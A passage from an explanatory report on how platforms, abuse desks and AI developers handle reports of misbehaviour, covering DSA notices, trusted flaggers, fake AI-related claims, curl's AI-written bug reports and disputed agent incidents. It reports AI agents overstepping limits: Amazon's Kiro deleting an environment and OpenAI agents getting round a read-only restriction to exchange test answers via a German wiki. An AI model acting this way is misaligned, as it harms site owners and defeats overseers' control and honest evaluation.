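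A surge in reviews can be difficult to explain. Hossain and colleagues found a sharp peak in reviews of Claude in March and April 2026 and noted that it coincided with major new features and changes to the limits on free use. Users annoyed by tighter limits would have had a true complaint. But Claude had also risen from 124th place on Apple's store in late January to first by the beginning of March, so it probably had many new users, and more users usually write more reviews. The study's reviews of Claude also begin in March, so there are no earlier months to compare.

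### How much information linked reports carry

Statisticians have a formula for how much information connected reports provide. Suppose n people each estimate the same thing, such as how well an assistant works, and their errors have the same variance, s², which measures how widely the errors are scattered. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

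The average of the n reports has a variance of

(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent reports would have a variance of s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reports:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.05 between them, 1,000 reports carry about as much information as 20 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) = 1,000 / 50.95 ≈ 20).

| Number of reports | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
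|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 2.0 |

As the number of reports grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between reports. At a correlation of 0.05, the effective number can never exceed 20, so an organiser who goes from 1,000 recruits to 10,000 adds almost nothing. A recipient who simply counted reports would think the case had become ten times stronger.

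The formula assumes that every report has equal weight and equally variable errors, and that the errors average out to zero. If all the reporters have the same prejudice against a company, their average will be wrong no matter how many there are. The formula also applies to estimates of a quantity, whereas one report with a complete log is enough to establish that an agent can delete calendar entries.

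The correlation, r, is hard to measure because it has to describe the reporters' errors, and people also agree when the same thing really happened to them. If a store calculated r from how similar the reviews looked, it would treat the 2,000 victims of the calendar fault as copies of one another. A safer method would be to look for specific links between reviewers, such as a shared post or payments from the same seller, and to try several plausible values of r.

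A single average for r can also hide useful evidence. Suppose 900 of 1,000 ratings copy one person's opinion and the other 100 are independent. If the store averages all 1,000, the result carries about as much information as 1.2 independent ratings. If it sets the 900 aside, it still has 100 independent ratings.

This is the best argument for separating a burst of off-topic reviews from the main score. A store can calculate the rating without those reviews but still show them under their own heading, so that readers can see what the dispute is about. The store has to identify the right 900 reviews, since a mistake could exclude the true complaints. Some rating systems instead give more weight to a claim when people who usually disagree with each other support it.

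### Mass flagging

Brigading can also silence people who report misbehavior. In mass flagging, people use many accounts to report someone's review, post or profile as spam or abuse, hoping the platform will remove it. If a user published a detailed description of an agent's misbehavior, a few hundred admirers of the product could get it taken down without disputing any of its claims.

Flagging takes less effort than writing a review and leaves fewer clues, because there may be no text to compare. The platform can still check when the flags arrived, how old the accounts are and whether they have flagged the same targets before.

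A platform can defend itself against mass flagging more easily than against bad ratings. Someone who flags a post claims that it breaks a particular rule, so a moderator can read the post and decide. One flag is enough to justify a look, and the next 999 add almost nothing. The danger is software that automatically hides a post after a set number of flags, because it gives control to whoever can gather the most accounts. A better design would let the number of flags affect only how soon a moderator looks. The author should also hear about the complaint and have a chance to answer, which Apple's procedure for reported reviews does not offer. Some platforms also suspend people who repeatedly misuse the reporting tools.

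### Who decides, and what happens to a false review

| Store | Who can report | What counts as support | Who decides | What happens to a false review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Anyone who downloaded the app there | A confirmed download | Apple | Apple blocks or removes it if it detects a breach of the rules |
| Google Play | Anyone who got the app there, with one rating each | The user's own experience, with no evidence required | Google, using software and staff | Google removes it if it detects a breach, and repeat or serious offenders may lose the right to post |

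Both stores also forbid inaccurate reviews, but neither explains how it would determine that a sincere customer was wrong. A user might delete a folder by accident and blame the assistant in a review. The review would be false, but it would come from a real account after real use, so neither the account nor the timing would look suspicious. The developer can reply beneath the review or ask the store to remove it. To judge the request, the store would need a record of the deletion, which would probably come from the developer.

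## Abuse reports and trusted reporters

An abuse report is a request for whoever controls an account, an internet address or a web page to act, for example by suspending the account or deleting the page. This differs from a bad review, which warns other customers. The recipient of an abuse report can act within minutes, and an innocent person can lose their account if the report is unjustified.

Outsiders mainly file two kinds of abuse report. They notify online platforms about material posted there, and site owners complain to the network or cloud company whose systems an attack comes from. European law regulates in detail how platforms handle notices. The handling of complaints to network and cloud companies depends mostly on custom and on each company's contract with its customers.

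### What a notice must contain

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its *Article 16* applies to every hosting service, meaning any company that stores material for other people. The service must let any person or organisation report material that they consider illegal, and its form must make it easy to supply four things:

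1. an explanation of why the material is illegal
2. its exact location, usually a web address
3. the reporter's name and email address, except for certain sexual offences against children
4. a statement that the reporter believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

The service must confirm receipt, make a decision and tell the reporter how to challenge the decision. If a notice is precise enough for a careful reader to see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the service counts as knowing about the material and may become liable for leaving it up. This applies whether the notice comes from a stranger or a well-known organisation.

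Suppose an AI agent falsely claims on a social network that a local baker was convicted of fraud. The baker can report the post without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote it, because the claim is false either way. But if an agent knocks the bakery's website offline by sending it 40,000 requests, Article 16 is little help, because no service is storing anything the baker wants removed.

### Appeals and suspensions

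Article 20 gives users whose posts a platform removed, and reporters whose notices it refused, at least six months to appeal to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the appeals, so software alone cannot decide them. The smallest platforms are exempt from this article and from the rules on trusted flaggers and misuse.

According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Independent dispute bodies, which hear further appeals outside the platform, overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so these figures are not error rates for all decisions.

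A platform's first refusal to act on a report is weak evidence that the report was false. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that from January to June 2025, people whose legal complaints had failed lodged 6,296 appeals. Facebook removed material after 2,687 appeals, about 43% of the number lodged. The percentage is approximate because some removals may follow appeals from an earlier period.

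The appeal also has to let people explain themselves. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's process made this difficult for users who disagreed with its decisions (The Irish Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online*, 2025).

Under Article 23, if someone frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" notices, a platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. A notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could tell it was unfounded without any real analysis. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of their notices were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

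The threshold protects honest reporters. Someone who sends 100 careful notices and loses 40 on difficult legal points should be safe, but someone who reports every post by a former employer as terrorism should not. The rule is less useful against mass flagging, because 1,000 accounts can each send one absurd notice without any of them doing so frequently.

It is also unclear how well platforms follow these rules. KPMG, a consultancy, reviewed the platforms' independent audits and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially those in Articles 20, 22 and 23.

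### Who becomes a trusted flagger

Under Article 22, platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has approved for their skill in identifying particular kinds of illegal content. Applicants must show that they have this expertise, are independent of online platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. The status is valid throughout the EU, but a flagger's notices get priority only within its area of expertise.

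The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* justifies giving priority to trusted flaggers' notices because they are expected to be more accurate than an average user's. Trusted flagger status therefore serves as a proxy for credibility. Platforms still make all removal decisions themselves.

*EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states on 6 November 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. They include child protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers and anti-piracy firms.

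Platforms had informal trusted flagger schemes long before the DSA. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a Commission study found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. These schemes often chose their members by reputation, so the DSA's published criteria are an improvement.

### How often platforms act on their notices

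Meta's figures allow a direct comparison for Facebook in the first half of 2025. The totals below add up the categories in its report.

| | Ordinary users | Trusted flaggers |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 653,888 | 401 |
| Notices that led to removal or restriction | 126,561 | 317 |
| Share acted on | 19% | 79% |
| Median time to action | 9.2 hours | 8.4 hours |

The flaggers' share may be too high because Meta left out 339 of their reports, none of which led to a removal. A technical fault had prevented Meta from assigning these reports to Facebook or Instagram. If all 339 had concerned Facebook, the share would fall to 43%, still more than twice the users' share.

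The gap also reflects more than accuracy. Nearly two thirds of the flaggers' notices concerned fraud and scams, while users sent 189,747 notices about defamation, where a reviewer often cannot tell whether the accusation is true. Facebook acted on only 16% of those defamation notices. Its reviewers may also have agreed with flaggers more readily because of their status. To separate these effects, Meta would have to show reviewers the same notices with and without the sender's name.

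Trusted flaggers prompt very few of the actions that platforms take in response to notices. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the records of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The platforms reported that notices from trusted flaggers led to about 3,500 actions, while notices from everyone else led to about 1.15 million.

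These counts are unreliable. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions on ordinary notices in its transparency report, but sent records of 1,755,538 to the EU's public database. TikTok's figures are also hard to reconcile with those of e-Enfance, a French child protection charity. e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) counts 1,021 notices to TikTok and 845 removals in 2025. TikTok (2025) counted 82 reports from all trusted flaggers in the first half of that year, and its transparency report attributed 120 actions to them in the second half.

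One possible explanation is that platforms record many of these removals as breaches of their own terms. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed staff from seven flagger organisations, some of whom suspected this. One interviewee had found perhaps fewer than ten of their organisation's reports in the public database, although it had sent dozens.

### The case for trusting by status

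There is only thin evidence for the faster decisions that supporters of trusted status expect. Facebook's median time to action was only 48 minutes shorter for trusted flaggers than for users. TikTok cut its median response time to trusted flaggers by 20 hours in the first half of 2025, but it handled very few of their reports.

There is better evidence that expertise helps. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that investigates disinformation and fraud, sent Meta 1,468 reports between April and December 2025. According to the *Debunk.org Trusted Flagger 2025 report*, these led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages and about 5.9 million advertisements. That is roughly 18 pages per report, and a user who saw a fraudulent advertisement from one of them would be unlikely to trace the others.

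A flagger is also easier to hold accountable than an ordinary user. It must publish an annual report on its notices and what the platforms did with them. If it sends a significant number of inaccurate or poorly supported notices, the platform must inform the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status. An ordinary user who loses the right to send notices can often open another account.

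### Objections and replies

A notice that receives priority can still be wrong. In 2025 TikTok removed 83% of what the French charity e-Enfance reported, Instagram 55.5%, Snapchat 43% and X 23%. Since the same charity prepared all these notices, the differences probably owe more to the platforms and the kinds of material than to its care. Better Internet for Kids reports that platforms removed 97% of what Point de Contact, another French flagger, reported in 29,640 notifications. A recipient could not have predicted either organisation's results from its trusted status alone.

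Supporters can correctly reply that the DSA never treats status as proof, since the platform still has to assess each notice. But this safeguard depends on reviewers being willing to disagree with a flagger. A hurried reviewer who knows that four out of five of a flagger's notices succeed may approve the next one without reading it properly. The user's right of appeal is the main protection against this.

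Flagger status also favours organisations over victims. One of the flaggers that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed spent more than 200 hours on its application. Several had no extra money for the work, and one platform let a flagger report only ten links at a time, through a page that expired after an hour. So causes without an established organisation may never have a flagger.

A victim can ask an existing flagger for help. One flagger, e-Enfance, runs a helpline that handled 44,028 cases in 2025 and sent platforms and messaging services 4,150 requests to remove content or accounts. But flaggers may use their status only within their approved area, and some do not take individual cases. Giving flaggers' notices priority does ordinary users little harm at present, because flaggers sent fewer than one in 1,600 of the notices in Meta's Facebook figures.

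Some flaggers also have a commercial interest in the result. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* that the Commission's draft guidelines would allow private companies, including copyright owners, to qualify under closer scrutiny. An anti-piracy firm may be independent of every platform and still depend on the film studios that pay it. Publishing its clients' names would help reviewers and users judge its notices.

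The most serious objection concerns officials acting as trusted reporters. On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public social media posts and apply for trusted flagger status. Frontex would also be able to ask national authorities to order the removal of posts or demand information about users. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the Commission to withdraw these powers because they expect platforms to treat the agency's notices as orders to remove posts.

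The Commission replies that its proposal respects the difference between a notice, which a platform may refuse, and an order. However, its draft guidelines advise regulators not to give trusted status to authorities that can issue removal orders. Frontex could only request an order, so it may fall outside the wording, but the reasoning still applies because a platform that refuses Frontex's notice may face an order next, and so has a reason to comply even if the notice is weak. Having separate bodies send notices and request orders would be safer.

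### Trusted reporters for AI agents

Regulators approve flaggers in categories that include scams, illegal speech, protection of minors and animal welfare. A flagger could use these categories to report a fraudulent advertisement that an agent had posted, but they do not fit an agent that deletes a customer's records or overwrites a wiki. A wiki's owner can also remove the text directly. The German wiki's moderator could delete the pages that OpenAI's agents had made but could not switch off the agents.

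An AI developer could set up its own priority channel for reports about agents. National computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, would be good candidates to use it. Latvia's team, CERT.LV, is already a trusted flagger for online violence. If 30 small websites complained to such a team about similar traffic, it could compare their logs and send the developer one well-documented report.

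Independence would be harder to arrange. Many of the organisations that know most about agents test them under agreements with developers, and may depend on those developers for access. A strict version of Article 22's independence test could exclude them. It would be more practical to require them to declare these relationships and to send their reports about a partner through the ordinary queue.

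A reporter's trusted status should decide only how soon someone reads their report. The developer would still need to reserve some staff time for reports from everyone else, since the first person to notice a new kind of misbehavior may be a club volunteer whom no response team has heard of.

### What a small website owner can do

Suppose automated traffic is slowing a volunteer's wiki and overwriting its pages. The volunteer can complain to the network the traffic comes from, even without knowing whether an AI agent is responsible.

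1. **Read the address.** The server's log normally records the internet address behind each request, the time, the page and the name the visiting program gave itself. The program can give any name it likes. If another company relays the site's traffic, the log may show the relay's address, and the volunteer will need that company's records or settings to find the original one.
2. **Find the abuse desk.** Five regional registries keep public records of which organisation holds each block of addresses. A free lookup usually gives an email address for the organisation's abuse desk, the staff who handle complaints about its customers. Large cloud companies often have a web form as well.
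3. **File the evidence.** The complaint should give the address, the exact times and time zone, some lines from the log, a description of the damage and the action requested. A cloud company may assign the same address to a different customer an hour later, so leaving out the time zone could direct suspicion at the wrong one.
4. **Wait.** The volunteer can meanwhile block the address, restore the pages and save a copy of the complete log. The desk may forward the complaint to its customer, issue a warning, suspend the service or do nothing. It may keep the outcome confidential to protect the customer's privacy.

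A cloud company can be a hosting service under Article 16, but a complaint about traffic does not identify any stored material, so the company probably has no duty to give the reporter a decision. If the traffic comes from 12 networks, the volunteer also has to write to 12 abuse desks, each with its own form.

### What the abuse desk can see

The desk can usually find out which customer was using the address, when the account opened and whether anyone else has complained about it. It may also have records showing that the address connected to the wiki at the stated time, which would be real verification.

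The abuse desk normally cannot read encrypted traffic and does not have the agent's instructions. It may be unable to tell an AI agent from an ordinary script. The model may be running at another company, with only the tool that carries out its commands on the rented server. If the customer is a company that runs agents for thousands of people, the desk can identify that company but not the operator behind a particular session.

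An abuse desk can stop an attack on a website by suspending the server behind it. To do that, the desk needs to establish which customer is responsible for the server, but not whether the cause is an agent, a faulty program or a person. An abuse complaint is therefore quicker to act on than a report about an agent's disobedience, but also less informative. The desk may close the case without anyone telling the model's developer, and the same agent could then attack from another network.

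Unlike the network, the developer could use the wiki's address and a time to search its records for sessions in which one of its agents visited the site. Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for its own review, so a search for one website over one afternoon should be feasible if the company has kept the records.

Public routes for such a request are patchy. Neither Anthropic's safety address nor OpenAI's bug bounty is designed for bystanders. Anthropic has also given site owners an address for problems with its crawler, the program that collects web pages, and asks them to write from an email account at the affected domain. This is a sensible way to check that a complaint comes from the site's owner, but the address covers only Anthropic's crawler, not the agents that customers run on Claude.

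### Who decides, and what happens to a false complaint

| Channel | Who can report | What counts as support | Who decides | What happens to a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notice to a platform in the EU | Any person or organisation | Reasons, an exact location and a statement of good faith, usually with a name | The platform, with a right of appeal at all but the smallest | The platform refuses it, and must suspend people who often send manifestly unfounded ones |
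| Trusted flagger's notice | An approved organisation, within its area of expertise | The same, with priority | The platform, with a right of appeal | The platform refuses it, and the regulator can withdraw the flagger's status after repeated poor notices |
| Complaint to an abuse desk | Anyone | An address, times and log extracts | The network or cloud company | The desk rejects or ignores it, with no common penalty |
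| Complaint to an AI developer | Depends on the developer and the route | No common standard | The developer | No common procedure |

Abuse desks have the least protection against a false complaint, since anyone can type a convincing log extract into an email. A desk that suspends a server on that evidence alone could take an innocent customer's business offline. The desk should first check its own records for the reported connection and, unless the damage is continuing, give the customer a chance to respond.

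## False and mistaken reports

A report is false if its central claim is untrue, whether the person who made it was mistaken or lying. The difference affects how a recipient should respond, because someone who misread a screen may correct the mistake when asked for details, while a liar can invent more details.

### How reports go wrong

Some false claims come from the agent. Lemkin correctly understood the Replit agent's output about the rollback, but the output was wrong.

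An exaggerated report overstates a real or possible problem. The makers of curl, a data transfer tool, used to pay $500 for a minor security flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, blamed the top prize for every report arriving labelled critical.

Screenshots are easy to fake. In May 2024, a viral screenshot seemed to show Google's AI search summaries suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Quartz, Google's Liz Reid wrote that dangerous answers about depression had never appeared and that many of the circulating screenshots were fake. She acknowledged that other strange answers were real, so dismissing every screenshot would also have been a mistake. Reid invited doubters to run the searches themselves, but Google could have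 changed the system in the meantime, so a different result would not prove that a screenshot was fake.

People can also blame an AI for something they did themselves. The loss of TV4's reality series may be an example. Anonymous sources blamed an agent, but nobody has shown that they had made the error themselves, and they may have been passing on a rumour. Alexey Grigorev, by contrast, blamed himself for the loss of 2.5 years of course data, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the loss to a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's account is more believable because it made him look careless.

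A language model can also describe an event that never happened. In May 2025 curl received a report of a new attack, with a demonstration and output from a debugger, a program that shows what software is doing when it fails. The report named a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. The sender may not have known, since Stenberg thinks many people believe that a chatbot asked to find a security flaw will find a real one.

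Smears are deliberate, and the people behind them may not care about the event they describe. A network of fake accounts that accused OpenAI of a data breach seems to have worked this way.

### The fake ChatGPT error message

On 18 June 2024, an X account that was arguing with another user posted what looked like a ChatGPT error message. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English, and indicated that the account had run out of credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Many people took this as evidence of Russian interference in the US election, though The Daily Dot noted that others thought the post looked wrong.

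OpenAI's *Hoax* (October 2024) concluded that the message could not have come from its models. The message imitated JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, but the JSON was invalid and the model's name was wrong. OpenAI believes that somebody wrote it by hand. Confusingly, OpenAI wrote in the summary at the top of its page that the account used AI to create the message.

OpenAI also found that its models had written earlier posts by the same X account. The user had mostly told the model to be argumentative, and it produced replies about motorcycles, fantasy games and whether the world is flat. The activity probably came from the United States. OpenAI banned the user, and X suspended the account.

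A partial check could therefore have made the hoax more convincing. An investigator who confirmed only that the account had posted text from OpenAI's models might also have believed the claim that its operator was Russian. Although anyone could see that the JSON was invalid, only OpenAI could match the earlier posts to one of its customers. The company had an interest in clearing its product, but its denial is more credible because it also admitted that its models had helped to bait strangers.

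The original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes when someone took a screenshot of it. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. According to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024), no other AI-related campaign in OpenAI's report spread as widely on social media.

### The false ChatGPT breach

In late 2025, a group of X accounts began posting variations of the complaint that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls these claims "entirely false". OpenAI released the report on 10 June 2026, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

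Most of the campaign's posts that OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. The company found no sign that the breach claims had spread beyond X or that any genuine account with a large following had repeated them.

OpenAI linked the accounts to China indirectly. It had banned a group of ChatGPT users who were producing comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and asked for risk assessments of protests and police incidents. One user called their own social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism.

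The accounts complaining of a breach repeatedly interacted with the X accounts that posted this group's material. Some reposted a ChatGPT-written post about US intelligence agencies. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently.

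This is good evidence that the accounts were fake and worked together, but weaker evidence of who ran them. OpenAI had traced the supposed troll's earlier posts to a customer, but it could not do the same for the breach claims because none of the accounts seemed to have posted text from its models. OpenAI calls the connection likely and says it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

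The fact that the accounts were fake also does not show that the claim was false. The same OpenAI report describes another China-linked campaign whose fake accounts shared legitimate news stories about data centres and electricity prices. OpenAI does not explain how it ruled out a breach, so outsiders mostly have to trust its denial. A real victim could have challenged it by producing leaked data that only ChatGPT held.

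### What machine-written reports did to curl

Stenberg's posts about curl give an unusually detailed picture of what happens when reports become almost free to write.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI-written reports | Less than a third of the 2026 rate | About one in six |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate, passing one a day by May | 15–16% |
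| One batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), about a fifth of all submissions were AI-written junk by July 2025. The maintainers asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

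At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty had paid out more than $100,000 since 2019 and uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. ITPro reported that Google also paused a bounty for open-source software because most of the automated submissions were invalid.

The reports then improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to March, and maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had noticed the same trend. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation than the end of the bounty, since the number of reports kept rising without any reward. Ending the bounty may have removed some of the junk, though Stenberg's first impression in early February was that it had made little difference.

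Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had almost disappeared by October. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. A maintainer who decided in 2025 to ignore AI-written reports would have lost little at the time, but a year later would have been ignoring every report. Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them rated high. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, curl had published only two others with that rating since 2021.

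Accurate reports tired the maintainers even more than junk did. For each one, they have to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and draft a public explanation. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, wrote that he was spending almost all his days on this work and that his wife had become concerned about his hours. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July. No emergency resulted, but in August Stenberg said it was too early to know whether the break had given attackers an advantage.

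In October about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. From 26 October the project asked people to submit reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help assess them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

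The next large batch came from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding flaws in open-source software, which sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. Following the advice in the one remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified earlier.

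Reports about AI agents could follow the same course. Curl's maintainers could expose the fake debugger report by looking for the function in their own code, but someone who receives an invented account of an agent deleting files cannot check it without access to the session records.

### True reports and narrow denials

A recipient who has read a hundred false reports may reject the next true one. Software can also reject true reports. Stenberg's slides for a February 2026 talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), list problems that include AI security analysers dismissing valid reports.

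Valid reports are harder to dismiss when the reporter can appeal to someone else. Curl's maintainers considered rejecting every low-severity report, but decided against it because another body could issue a CVE number for any real vulnerability they rejected.

Companies have another reason to dismiss reports about their own agents. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in December. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

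Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions. The interruption affected one service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also told The Decoder (2026) that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

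Both accounts could be true. The wrong permissions would explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An ordinary script with the same permissions would have deleted the environment only if someone had written it to do so. Amazon's rebuttal does not address whether Kiro made that choice. The company's remedy, a mandatory second reviewer for access to live systems, doesn't settle the question either, because it would guard against both a careless engineer and a reckless agent.

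Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. If so, the denial was correct about AWS, but many readers would have taken it to mean that there was no second event.

Coverage of the dispute also introduced errors. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) states as fact that AWS suffered at least two outages after Kiro made "unauthorized changes". Amazon disputes the number, and the Financial Times' sources said the engineers had allowed the changes.

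A similar argument followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its systems for letting the engineer's error spread so far, but the bad advice was surely part of the cause. Amazon did have a fair complaint about the coverage. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that other outlets had repeated false claims after the Financial Times corrected some of them.

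Nolan adds that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Someone may have removed it because it was wrong, or because it was true but embarrassing.

Reporters can avoid this kind of argument by not insisting on a single culprit. Jeremy Crane, who lost PocketOS's database, criticised the agent but put more blame on the systems around it, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's system had not asked for confirmation before the deletion, and the access keys had permissions that were too broad. These claims are easier to check than a claim about the agent's judgement.

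### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

Stenberg told an audience in February that every way of limiting reports makes it harder to submit any report. This is hardest on people reporting for the first time, who have no reputation and do not know the rules.

**Requiring evidence** is the fairest filter if the recipient asks only for things the reporter could have. A bystander, for example, would not have the agent's instructions. Length does not make evidence better, as the fake debugger output showed. Curl asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words, which takes most newcomers a few minutes. This is harder for people who rely on AI to write in English, so a recipient should accept a clumsy paragraph or one in another language.

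A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 if the bug proved real. A reporter would need to be right at least half the time to avoid losing money. If only confirmed vulnerabilities counted, a reporter with curl's 16% success rate would lose an average of $6.80 per report. If ordinary bugs counted too, about 59% of curl's reports in 2026 would have qualified, and the average reporter would have made a small profit. A company that sends thousands of reports could absorb the losses, but a club volunteer might give up when asked to pay. Refunding the $10 for every honest report, including mistaken ones, would be fairer, but somebody would have to judge which reports were honest.

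Bans and public shaming do the most harm to people who use their real names, while a dishonest reporter can return under a new name. Recipients should reserve these penalties for faked evidence and repeated abuse. A gentler measure is to limit how many unresolved submissions each person can have. Curl now allows each contributor two open proposals for code changes, and a similar limit on reports would hardly affect a newcomer with one complaint.

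**Right of reply.** Giving the accused company a chance to answer puts the reporter at little risk if the recipient forwards the question without the reporter's name. The Financial Times included Amazon's "user error" defence in its original story, so readers could weigh it. The recipient should ask separately whether the event happened, whether an agent was involved, whose agent it was and what its operator had allowed. Amazon would have found it harder to answer those four questions with "entirely false". The company should have a deadline but no veto, and the reporter should be able to respond.

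**Public correction.** Curl's policy is to explain every rejected report, which helps newcomers write a better one next time. But a public rejection can damage a beginner's reputation for years, so the notice should distinguish an honest mistake from a fabrication and leave out the reporter's name where possible. Corrections should also be quick. OpenAI published its findings on the fake error message more than three months after the post went viral, when most people who had shared it were unlikely to be looking for a correction.

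## Establishing that it was an agent, and whose

According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, a volunteer moderator of DseWiki found new pages full of links on 2 June 2026 and cleaned them up as spam. DseWiki is a German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Spam is the usual explanation for such pages, and the moderator had no obligation to look for another. Three months later, four outside researchers attributed the edits to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed this the next day. The case is a good test of how much outsiders can establish, because the researchers had no access to OpenAI's records.

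### From spam to a named company

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the researchers searched the public web for other traces of agents. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included the old wiki software that DseWiki resembles. They found the edits in late August.

On 4 September, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) published about 18,000 posts by agents in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Roughly 17,000 were on DseWiki, which people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history and put the data online so that anyone could check their work.

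The agents had been answering timed sets of questions that required looking things up. They were supposed to read the web but not write to it. They got round that restriction and used the wiki to exchange answers.

OpenAI's first response appears in Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that broke the news. A spokesperson said the company could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not been able to review, because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share it. The complaint is fair, since the developer is best able to check such a claim. But the spokesperson also said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach, which would be hard to know without looking into it.

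On Saturday 5 September, a day after Friday's statement, which could have been read as a denial, OpenAI said that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It did not say when it had found out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived.

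### The researchers' evidence

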